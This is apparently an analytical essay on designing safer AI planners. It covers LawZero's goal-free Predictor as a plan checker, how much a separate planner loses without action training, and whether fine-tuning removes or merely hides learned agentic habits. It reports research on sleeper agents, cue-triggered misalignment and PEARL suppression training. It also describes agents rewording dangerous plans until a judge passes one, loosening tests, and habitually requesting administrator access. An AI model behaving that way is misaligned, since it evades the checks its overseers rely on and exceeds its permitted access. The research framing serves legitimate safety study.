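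An agent that searches through plans also finds the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly clears one dangerous plan in a thousand, and the agent submits 1,000 variations of a dangerous plan. If the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident answers become rare across the questions the system will actually face. But an agent that keeps rewording a plan until it passes changes which questions the system faces.

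Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold is sensitive to consequences. They reply that its goals and criteria are explicit, so people can inspect them, whereas an agent's goals may be hidden in its weights. They also concede that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". The safety of agents built on top of the Predictor is outside the paper's scope, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agentic extensions as current research.

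Using a predictor without goals is a reasonable reply to the worry about hidden goals. The Predictor isn't rewarded when a plan succeeds, so it has no incentive to conceal that plan C leaves an administrator account behind. Code selects the plan while the system is running, so the selection doesn't strengthen any habits in the weights. The retailer can read the selection rule and change it the same day. But if a developer trained the plan-writing model on the selected plans, that training could strengthen the model's habits.

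The reply is less convincing about the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their analysis doesn't need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the Predictor's training. However, a scaffold that searches for the highest-scoring plan puts this pressure on the definition, which is how plan C gets through.

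A developer can reduce the pressure by searching less. The scaffold could choose at random among plans that meet a fixed threshold. If the threshold is a 40% chance of passing the tests, honest plans, which pass half the time, qualify along with test-loosening ones, so the chance of choosing a test-loosening plan stays at 5%. At 80%, only the test-loosening plans qualify, so the threshold has to be one that honest plans can meet. Lu and Bengio describe something closer to this approach, with thresholds for permitting an action but no selection of the best one. Alternatively, the scaffold could show the engineer every acceptable plan with its estimated risks and let the engineer choose, as in Drexler's planning services.

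Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle recover the word-by-word predictions of an ordinary language model. A scaffold could therefore generate a plan without an agent by repeatedly querying the Predictor for what an expert planner would write next. But the plan would imitate the expert, including any aims or bad habits, and the approach would lose much of the intended benefit of marking claims. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, mainly to prevent misuse. A developer who wants no agent anywhere would probably have to use candidate plans written by humans or by a planner trained by imitation.

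### What exists so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from a trained Predictor, including any measurement of how well it can judge plans. The 2026 paper proposes experiments but reports none. One would check whether a model gives consistent answers when the same claim is worded differently. The paper also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on marked data. This would not implement the full design, but it could show whether the approach improves safety or reasoning.

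The papers on LawZero's research page report one set of experiments, which tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. These experiments have little bearing on planning. Fornasiere and colleagues say work on Scientist AI is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating the project's core components. In September, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported government funding of 300 million Canadian dollars. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* said researchers were still building the system.

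Scale may be the hardest requirement. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. A weaker Predictor could still help judge migration plans, since checking a plan may be easier than writing one. But an agent that understands the database better than the Predictor could propose plans with risks the Predictor misses.

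## How much planning ability would a separate planner give up?

Even with a reliable judge of plans, a developer needs a model that can write good ones, and a model without action training may write worse plans. Using separate weights could also lower task success, because a planner and an executor that never trained together may interpret the same plan differently. In the closest comparisons so far, each of these two problems lowered task success by between 0 and about 13 percentage points. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small agents that carry out their own plans, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a dedicated planner would lose.

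### What training on answers can still provide

A separate planner could still benefit from reinforcement learning if it branched off after the model was trained on answers but before it was trained on actions. GLM-5's developers ran the two stages in that order. Reinforcement learning on answers can teach a model to keep track of constraints and to abandon a line of reasoning that fails, and a planner needs both skills. The model could still learn to fool a weak checker, but it would get no practice at working around permission errors, because this training doesn't produce them.

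Formal planning problems are a good test of these skills. The starting situation, permitted moves and goal are all explicit, so a program can check a whole plan without anyone carrying it out. A program can also check the plans in TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips. Given a user's request, the model can search nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and other details. Its itinerary fails if it violates any of the user's explicit constraints, such as the travel dates, or any unstated commonsense ones, such as a ban on overlapping journeys.

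*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 produced a passing plan for 11.3% of the requests and GPT-5 for 21.2%. GPT-5's itineraries satisfied 81% of the commonsense constraints and 75% of the explicit ones, but rarely satisfied all of them. It repeated restaurants, booked fewer nights than a hotel's minimum and sometimes left out the journey home.

These scores are still far above the 0.6% that GPT-4 Turbo achieved when the benchmark came out in 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. Training on answers probably explains some of the improvement. But o3 and GPT-5 also learned to use tools, so we can't tell from their scores how much each kind of training contributed.

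A planner can also use other software to search for a valid plan. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Hao and colleagues that reached 93.9% correctness on the benchmark. Its language model translates the request into logical constraints, and an external solver finds an itinerary that satisfies them. A dedicated planner could do the same without any action training. This works best when someone can state every constraint precisely. It would help the retailer less, because a solver can't account for a billing job that is missing from its constraints.

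### What rewards add to imitation

Zhu and colleagues also trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 180 TravelPlanner requests, using GRPO. The model could look things up for as many as 30 steps before it wrote the itinerary. In the version with partial credit, the reward was

*f* × (*c* + *h* + *C* + *H* + *P*)

Here *f* is 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The terms *c* and *h* are the shares of commonsense and explicit constraints that the itinerary satisfies. *C* is 1 if it satisfies every commonsense constraint, *H* is 1 if it satisfies every explicit one, and *P* is 1 if it satisfies both sets. In the all-or-nothing version, the reward was *f* × *P*. The table gives the percentage of itineraries that passed.

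| Model | Untrained | All-or-nothing reward, 500 steps | Partial credit, 500 steps | Partial credit, peak in longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.9 |

The smaller model learned nothing useful from the all-or-nothing reward, probably because it almost never produced a valid itinerary. GRPO relies on differences in score between attempts, so it provides no training signal when every attempt scores 0.

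This gain of more than 50 points may not all come from action training. The main results include no model trained by imitation for comparison. The untrained 8B model never delivered an itinerary, and the 32B model did so only 41.9% of the time, so imitating a few hundred good examples might have fixed a large part of the problem.

The reward also depended only on the text of the itinerary. The tools looked up information and did arithmetic, and training involved no bookings or feedback from actual trips. Zhu and colleagues call their method agentic reinforcement learning, but a developer could train a dedicated planner in nearly the same way, using read-only search and a program to score the plans.

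Their results on Natural Plan, a separate benchmark, are more informative. Its prompts already contain the flight times or calendars, so the model only has to write a plan. After 2,000 steps of TravelPlanner training, the 32B model's score rose from 11.3% to 19.5% on trips, from 77.0% to 80.2% on meetings and from 32.2% to 34.4% on calendars. Practice with tools thus improved its plan-writing by an average of 4.5 points, even on tasks that required no tools. The 8B model gained only 1.2 points on average.

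After 1,000 more training steps, the 8B model's scores on trip and calendar planning fell slightly below where they had started. Its score on τ-bench, which tests customer-service work with tools, kept rising, to 15.1% from 9.5% before training. So more training with tools doesn't always make a model better at writing plans.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) studied imitation followed by reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played 1,024 games, writing a new plan every few moves. The team fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on these games and another on the same moves with the plans deleted. The copy trained with plans played better, so imitation alone taught it something useful about planning.

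Reinforcement learning then rewarded both copies for progress in the game, with a small penalty for the length of each plan. The planning agent learned faster than the one without plans and reached the harder achievements more consistently. It also learned to follow plans written by a person, and with those plans it collected diamonds, which it couldn't do without them. Imitation alone didn't teach the model to follow a person's plans.

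That last result is encouraging for dedicated planners because it suggests that action training helps partly by making a model better at carrying out plans, which is the executor's job. A developer could keep that part of the benefit by giving all the action training to the executor and none to the planner. The experiment can't show how large that part is, because Paglieri and colleagues used one model for both jobs and trained both skills together.

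The same study suggests that a dedicated planner might lack the ability to judge when to replan. An untrained Llama model did best when it replanned at moderate intervals, and worse when it planned before every move or never. An agent can learn from experience when its plan is out of date. A separate planner has to rely on a fixed schedule, or on an executor that detects an outdated plan and requests a new one.

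*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also compares two groups of models on household, crafting and puzzle tasks. One group imitated demonstrations that included plans, and the other learned by reinforcement learning without explicit plans. Average scores were almost equal for Qwen2.5-7B (63.5 for imitation and 63.6 for reinforcement learning) and Llama-3.1-8B (63.8 and 63.3). For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning scored higher (67.0 against 62.6).

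The averages combine familiar and unfamiliar tasks, on which the results differed. For Qwen2.5 and Llama, imitation was about 2 points better on the kinds of task in the training data, while reinforcement learning was about 3 points better on new kinds. Real projects will often involve unfamiliar problems, so the result on new kinds of task matters more for a planner. But only the models trained by imitation had plans to guide them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

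Results for the planners from earlier sections are also mixed. Plan-and-Act's planner learned by imitation and still helped its system beat the agent that supplied the demonstrations. But about half of EAGLET's benefit on household chores came from reinforcement learning.

### A controlled study of where planning ability comes from

All these experiments started from finished models, whose earlier training is partly unknown. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial crafting tasks. The model has to make a target item from a set of materials, some of which are useless. It must know the recipes, work out which intermediate items it needs and combine them in the right order. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones at least 9.

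Much of the planning ability came from the training examples. Models that learned to write out the chain of recipes before each action had a success rate on long tasks 45.8 points higher than models that learned to choose the action directly. The examples also had to include long tasks. A model trained only on short ones solved 93% of the short test tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none of the long ones. It solved 11.5% of the long tasks when 5% of the available long examples were added, and 78.5% when half were added.

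Men and colleagues then tested what further training adds. They started with three models trained on examples of different quality. Good examples showed how to work backwards from the target to the materials, while poor ones showed materials being picked from the inventory without working out what the target required. Each model received one of two kinds of further training. In the first, GRPO rewarded the model only if it made the target item, which is outcome-based action training in a very simple world. In the second, on-policy distillation, the model made its own attempts and a teacher model showed at every token which continuations it favoured.

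The table gives the average success rate across short, medium and long tasks, in percent.

| Examples | Before further training | Outcome reward, short tasks | Outcome reward, medium tasks | Outcome reward, long tasks | Teacher, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Half good, half poor | 26.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| One third good, two thirds poor | 15.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

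Action training added nothing when the examples were good. When good and poor examples were evenly mixed, it added between 10 and 13 points, because it made the model use the better way of planning more often. When most examples were poor, it helped only if the training tasks were short. Long attempts mixed so many good and bad moves that the model couldn't learn which were which from a single reward at the end.

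Men and colleagues explain this by distinguishing planning patterns from planning knowledge. Patterns are general ways of working, such as starting from the goal and listing what is missing. Knowledge consists of particular facts, such as recipes. They argue that reinforcement learning is good at selecting among patterns the model already has, but that its updates are too small to teach the model many separate facts, which are better learned from examples.

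If this holds for larger models, carefully selected example plans could replace a lot of action training. The retailer's planner could learn from written records that long copying jobs tend to time out, and from good migration plans to compare old and new orders before the switch. Filtering out bad plans would also take far fewer resources than running thousands of migrations.

Even for the model trained on an equal mix of good and bad examples, cleaning up the data would have worked better than outcome rewards. The model trained only on good examples scored 79.3% without further training, about twice what the mixed-data model reached after outcome rewards. But a developer can't always tell which plans are good without trying them.

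The teacher looks like an attractive alternative, since it helped in both cases where the examples were mixed. But a strong teacher will often be an agent checkpoint, which brings back the risk of hidden traits. A teacher from a different model family reduces that risk but may disrupt what the student has already learned. In Men and colleagues' experiments, when the teacher's recipes for the same items differed from the student's, distillation damaged the student's recipes without fully replacing them.

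With the even mixture of examples and long training tasks, the model trained on outcomes solved 54.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46.4% for the model trained by the teacher. The averages don't show this advantage. Outcome rewards preserved more variety, which a developer who generates eight plans and has a judge pick one might miss with a planner trained by a teacher.

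The crafting tasks are much simpler than real projects. Recipes never change, nothing breaks unexpectedly, and the model never has to look for hidden dependencies. Action training might improve planning more in a company's codebase, where much of planning is finding out how things work. The model also carried out its own plans, so the gains from reinforcement learning could include better execution as well as better planning.

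### The cost of separate weights

Even if a planner with its own weights got the same action training as an agent, it might still do worse than one that shares weights with its executor, because it would have less opportunity to learn what the executor can do and how the executor interprets instructions.

Lu and colleagues designed PilotRL to address this concern. They trained one model to both plan and execute, in three stages. The model first learns to follow plans from a stronger model, then to write good plans itself, and finally to do both well enough to finish the task. For comparison, they also trained a separate planner and executor from the same base model. The table shows the average scores on six sets of tasks.

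| Base model | One model for both roles | Separate planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 67.1 |

Using separate models lowered the average score by 3.9 points, or 5.6% of the shared model's score. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence for developing planning and execution in one model. However, the separate models also skipped the final training stage, in which the shared model learned to coordinate its two roles. Changing the training schedule alone can have a comparable effect. The shared model's average fell by 2.3 points when the team gave it all three stages' rewards at once instead of in sequence.

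A fairer comparison would have trained the separate models together too. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environments during training, supplied some of the rewards and graded the final results, so part of any gap could reflect that model's biases. Because the separate planner was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for task success, the experiment did not test a planner without action training.

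In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how planners and executors fail to coordinate. They had the planner and executor each report basic facts about the same game situation, such as how many boxes were on their targets or whether a wall blocked the player. In 85% of the failed attempts they analysed, the two roles contradicted each other at least once, and in 31% the executor failed to pursue the planner's goal.

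Sharing weights didn't prevent these contradictions. The reports conflicted at 26.5% of the handovers with Claude Opus 5 in both roles, and at 41.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles. Some of this is the random variation any model shows when answering the same question twice, but for Opus 5 the disagreement between roles was 22.8 percentage points higher than that variation. The two roles' different instructions and histories apparently led the same model to interpret a scene differently.

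The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models by imitation. In some configurations, they trained one model as both planner and executor on a pooled set of examples. In another, they trained a 32-billion-parameter planner and an 8-billion-parameter executor on separate sets. They compared ordinary examples of planning and acting with examples in which the planner and executor detect and resolve a contradiction. The table gives success rates in percent for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and MiniGrid, a set of small navigation tasks.

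| Game and examples | Shared 8B | Shared 32B | Separate 32B planner and 8B executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 35.6 | 50.7 | 45.4 |
| Sokoban, resolving contradictions | 49.1 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| MiniGrid, ordinary | 7.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| MiniGrid, resolving contradictions | 24.8 | 33.9 | 27.8 |

The separate pair scored between the two shared models every time. Its executor was also smaller, with 8 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't isolate the effect of separation. Testing two separate 32B models would have done that, but this comparison doesn't include them.

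The separate pair with practice in resolving contradictions did better on both games than the shared 32B model with ordinary examples, even though the pair's executor was much smaller. So practice at coordination can make up for separate weights, at least in simple games. Dividing the work also lowered the success rate when the weights stayed the same. On Sokoban, a 32B model trained on ordinary examples as a single agent succeeded 60.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% when it alternated between planner and executor.

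The retailer could use this idea by having the planner list the facts its migration plan relies on, such as the size of each table and which programs write to it. The executor would check the list against the live system before changing anything, and return the plan if something didn't match. This might catch the billing job the engineer left out, provided the executor can see which programs use the old tables.

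A planner and an executor can also share some weights and keep others separate. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes a research system in which the planner and the model that writes the answer use separate LoRA adapters on the same Qwen3-8B model. Reinforcement learning trains the planner's adapter first. The answering model starts from weights that include this adapter and is then trained with reinforcement learning itself. It inherits what the planner learned, and its own training needn't affect the planner. A developer could use the same order to teach an executor something about how the planner tends to write plans, without letting the executor's action training change the planner.

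### Cursor's choice of planner

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes much larger projects at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on a single project, including an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents completed them. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for coding. Cursor now uses a different model for each role when that works better.

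This observation comes from a demanding setting, and it suggests that the best coding model needn't be the best planner. But it doesn't help much in judging whether action training improves planning, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on both models. At most, it shows that specializing in coding can make a model worse at planning, and even that is uncertain because GPT-5.2 was also the newer model and Lin gives no figures. Cursor's planners were also agents, able to explore the code and start further planners.

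### What a fair test would need

To measure what a planner loses without action training, a developer would have to vary only that training. A good starting point is a checkpoint that has finished reinforcement learning on answers but hasn't begun reinforcement learning on actions.

1. Copy the checkpoint. Train one copy on actions, as for an ordinary agent. Spend the same amount of computing on the other copy, using more problems with checkable answers and plans scored by a judge. Without this step, the agent could win simply because it had more training.
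2. Fine-tune both copies on the same example plans, so that they know the format equally well. These plans shouldn't come from an agent with the same base model.
3. Give both planners the same projects, tools and opportunities to replan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that the effects of a model and of the software around it are hard to disentangle.
4. Have one frozen executor from another model family carry out all the plans, and measure success with tests that neither planner has seen. Neither planner would then have the advantage of sharing the executor's weights.
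5. Repeat the test with the trained agent as the executor. If its own plans gain more from this change than the other planner's plans do, the difference estimates the value of shared weights.

Each project should have two versions. In one, the planner receives a complete briefing. In the other, it gets only the goal and read-only access to the code, and has to find the relevant facts itself. Suppose the success rates were as follows (the numbers are invented).

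| Planner | Complete briefing | Goal and read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| With action training | 80% | 74% |
| Without action training | 78% | 56% |

The planner without action training is 2 points behind when it has all the facts and 18 points behind when it has to find them. The additional 16 points would come from weaker investigation, and the developer might recover many of them by having a separate agent write the briefing. If the gap were 18 points in both cases, a better briefing wouldn't help, and the developer would have to accept worse plans or find another way to train the planner.

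The test would need about 1,600 independent tasks per planner to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference). Giving both planners the same tasks would probably reduce that number. The developer would also need to repeat the training several times, because a single run of each kind could easily put the wrong planner ahead. In Zhu and colleagues' five runs of the 32B model with the all-or-nothing reward, the 95% confidence interval for the average success rate extended 14 points in each direction.

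None of the studies above meets these conditions. Men and colleagues come closest, because they start from identical weights and vary only the further training. But they add outcome-reward training on top of the earlier training without giving the comparison model an equal amount of extra compute, and each model carries out its own plans. Researchers could improve on this with few resources by keeping the same crafting tasks and having one frozen executor follow written plans from both kinds of model.

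## Does later fine-tuning remove agentic dispositions or only hide them?

A developer who wants to keep an agent's skill at investigating a codebase can fine-tune the finished agent to write more restrained plans. It is hard to tell from the plans alone whether this removes the habits the agent learned in action training or only hides them.

In experiments so far, the right prompt or a little retraining has often brought back behavior that ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed, though some methods leave much less to bring back than others. Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and none of the experiments below measured plans.

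### Three tests for removal

Suppose the retailer's agent habitually asks for administrator access in its migration plans. The developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand plans that request only the access each step needs, and the habit disappears from plans it writes in response to short chat prompts. Three further tests would help show whether the habit is gone.

1. Give the model prompts that resemble its original training. For an agent, that means a full repository, tool descriptions and a log with a permission error in it.
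2. Retrain the model on examples of the habit, and count how many it takes to bring the habit back.
3. Retrain a comparable model that never had the habit in the same way. Almost any model can learn to ask for administrator access, so fast relearning means little without this comparison.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Requests for access, chat prompts | Requests for access, full repository and logs | Examples needed to reach 20% |
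|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before restraint training | 30% | 35% | Already above 20% |
| Agent after restraint training | 1% | 2% | 300 |
| Checkpoint from before action training, with the same restraint training | 1% | 1% | 2,000 |

The fine-tuned agent does well with both kinds of prompt, but it relearns the habit almost seven times as fast as the comparison model, so the training only hid the habit. If both models needed about 2,000 examples to pick up the habit, the developer could reasonably say it was gone. The comparison model must also be given the same restraint training, because it might slow relearning in any model.

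Inspecting the weights can't replace these tests. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five open models to weaken or remove an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. Yet this training had reversed only about 0.4% of the edit, so the models had regained the behaviour in some other way. Most developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but an unwanted behaviour might return in the same way.

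### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

An older view is that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper of new behaviour around abilities that stay largely intact. A related worry is that fine-tuning may also leave unwanted dispositions in place. The best-known evidence for this is from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only after a trigger. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke it.

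More recent work suggests that the wrapper view is partly right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to give the same answer to a question with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods they compared made the models follow hints less often. But a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, still carried the hint to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they had without the hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

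The training also worked best when the hint came before the question, as it did in the training prompts. When the hint came at the end, two of the methods reduced hint-following by less than a tenth. A method based on reinforcement learning was much less sensitive to position in one of the models, so some methods seem to hide the behavior more thoroughly than others.

### Misaligned answers behind a coding prompt

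A model's behaviour can depend on context even when nobody has deliberately planted a trigger. Earlier work found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless data prevents this.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Each model then answered eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

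The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. The format had brought back the broad misbehaviour unrelated to code, including harmful advice and extreme views.

A topic can trigger misaligned answers, just as a format can. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

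The results were very different when GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless chats. Under the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the coding prompt, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

### Why the order of training matters so much

The amount of harmless data doesn't explain the difference. The 20% mixture has four harmless examples for every insecure one. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so sequential training used fewer than two harmless examples for every insecure one.

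Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, though they don't directly explain the gap. A toy calculation shows how these changes could produce it. Let *s* be the log odds of a misaligned answer in an ordinary chat, and *s* + *c* the log odds in a coding context. The original model has *s* = −6 and *c* = 0, so 0.25% of its answers are misaligned in each context.

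With mixed data, the chats push *s* down while the insecure code pushes *s* + *c* up. Fitting both requires a large *c*. If training ends with *s* = −8 and *s* + *c* = 2, then *c* is 10, and the model is misaligned in 0.03% of chats and 88% of coding contexts.

When the insecure code comes first, nothing in the data distinguishes *s* from *c*. Training raises each by 4, to *s* = −2 and *c* = 4, which brings their sum from −6 to 2. The model is now misaligned in 12% of chats and 88% of coding contexts. The later chats lower *s* to −8 and leave *c* unchanged. The sum is then −4, so 1.8% of answers in coding contexts are misaligned.

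Training on mixed data therefore teaches a model to behave differently in the two contexts, whereas training in sequence does so only incidentally. The invented numbers follow the same pattern as the measured ones, though their values aren't meant to match.

The toy model also shows why a rate of 0.41% wouldn't establish removal. After the harmless training, *c* is still 4, and new insecure code has to raise the log odds in coding contexts by 6 to restore the behaviour, compared with 8 for a model that never had it. The 0.41% rate measures answers to prompts and doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn the behaviour.

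The situation is more favourable when a developer finishes training an agent and then fine-tunes it only on restrained plans. But a product like Claude Code uses the same weights to plan and to act, so its developer may keep agent tasks in the training data alongside the plans to preserve the model's coding skill. Training would then reward pushing through obstacles in some contexts and restraint in others, as in the mixture. GLM-5's final distillation step, meant to restore lost skills, could also restore habits learned with them.

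### Why a planning request may bring the habit back

A plan-only request can closely resemble the start of a training rollout, especially if it includes a repository, failing tests and a log. If the developer fine-tuned the planner only on tidy written requests, its agentic dispositions could persist when it receives requests like these in practice.

The most relevant evidence is a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, because its models had learned to misbehave through reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, safety training on chats eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests.

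Telling the model not to act may not be a reliable safeguard either. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to try to tie the persona to it. Without the instruction, most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, although results varied widely between training runs. An instruction's wording can evidently act as a cue even when the instruction means the opposite. An instruction not to edit files might likewise trigger behavior learned from sessions in which the agent edited files, though nobody seems to have tested this.

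Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers are unlikely to guess the right cues unless they know the training data. An agent's developer has an advantage because it knows what the agent's training sessions looked like.

The developer could try to fix this by training the model on restrained plans from live sessions as well as from written requests. The developer would still need to test sessions unlike those in the new training data, because Gupta and colleagues found that training with hints in several positions changed where the fix worked.

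### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Earlier research found that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A response that begins badly tends to continue badly, and this training gives a model little practice at recovering. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), which gives the model that practice.

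First, the misaligned model answers each training prompt 50 times, and a judge model keeps the misaligned answers. The developer can then optionally fine-tune the model briefly on good answers. The last stage is a version of GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several answers from scratch. It also takes one or more bad answers, each cut off at a random point, and writes several continuations of each. The judge scores only the new text, and training compares each continuation with others that start from the same point.

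For a migration planner, one bad start might be "Step 1: switch every script to the administrator account so that no step can fail." The planner would earn a high reward for withdrawing that step and listing the access each script needs, and a low reward for carrying on. Once the model had mostly stopped writing such openings, ordinary GRPO would rarely give it practice at correcting them. Nearly all its plans would then score well, and the differences in reward would be too small for GRPO to teach it much.

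To test PEARL, He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples that Dubiński et al. used, which made 29.5% of its answers to the eight open questions misaligned. They tried several ways of suppressing the behaviour, using 500 safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, and then retrained each model on insecure code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column corresponds to three passes through the 6,000 examples.

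| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Original model, no suppression training | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour at first, but much of it came back, while PEARL's rate stayed under 2% throughout. PEARL normally generates more answers per prompt, but that doesn't fully explain its lower rate. When both methods generated 24 answers per prompt, GRPO reached 1.50% after the full retraining and PEARL 0.12%. The main results used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward and to grade the answers, but PEARL also had much lower rates than supervised fine-tuning under three other judge models.

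PEARL did less well when the misbehaviour had a specific cue. He et al. trained other models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that named a wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%, and PEARL cut it to 2.0%. Retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating raised the rates to 35.5% and 21.8% respectively. At the batch size used, 2,000 examples amount to only about 16 weight updates.

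Qwen3-4B was an exception to PEARL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. The two methods were about equal after 500 examples of cheating, but after 2,000, the model with supervised fine-tuning cheated much less. He et al. attribute this to the training data, which targeted the problem directly by pairing the planted hints with correct reasoning.

Some agentic habits might have an equally clear cue. If the retailer's planner uses the administrator account only after permission errors, the developer can write good plans for those cases. A general tendency to expand a project's scope has no single cue, so PEARL would probably work better for it.

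Harmless training can also bring back a suppressed behaviour. He et al. trained the suppressed GPT-OSS-20B models on 6,000 mathematics and coding problems with no examples of cheating. The cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. The broader misbehaviour from insecure code hardly changed. Developers who update a planner's coding skills should therefore test again for suppressed behaviours.

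### Whether PEARL removes the behaviour

The last row of the table above comes closest to the third test. He and colleagues label this model only "Base", but its starting scores match those of GPT-OSS-20B before it saw any insecure code. After 18,000 examples, its misalignment rate reached 26.52%, well above the rates for all three suppressed models. Taken literally, this would mean that even supervised fine-tuning had removed the behaviour, since it was harder to bring back than to induce in a model that never had it.

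But the original model received none of the additional safety training. Those 500 safety questions might make any model more resistant to insecure code, even one that was never misaligned. A matched control would give the original GPT-OSS-20B the same PEARL training and then the same insecure code. If it resisted better than the formerly misaligned model, some trace of the old behaviour would remain in the latter. The cheating experiments also lack a control, because none of their results after retraining come from a model that had never learned to cheat.

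The graded questions were also asked without the coding prompt from *Conditional misalignment*. PEARL trained on general safety questions, so a model could do well on such questions and still misbehave when asked for a Python string.

The experiments show that fine-tuning durably suppresses the habit rather than removing it. The distinction may matter less to a developer than it sounds, because a habit that did not return after 18,000 examples designed to restore it is unlikely to return during ordinary updates. It matters more if the prompts that could trigger the habit are common, as they would be for a coding planner.

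PEARL also needs a judge that can detect the habit. An answer that recommends expired medicine is easier to catch than a plan that includes an unnecessary rewrite of the billing job. He and colleagues warn that a judge may be less effective at filtering subtle or context-dependent behaviour.

### When restraint training comes last

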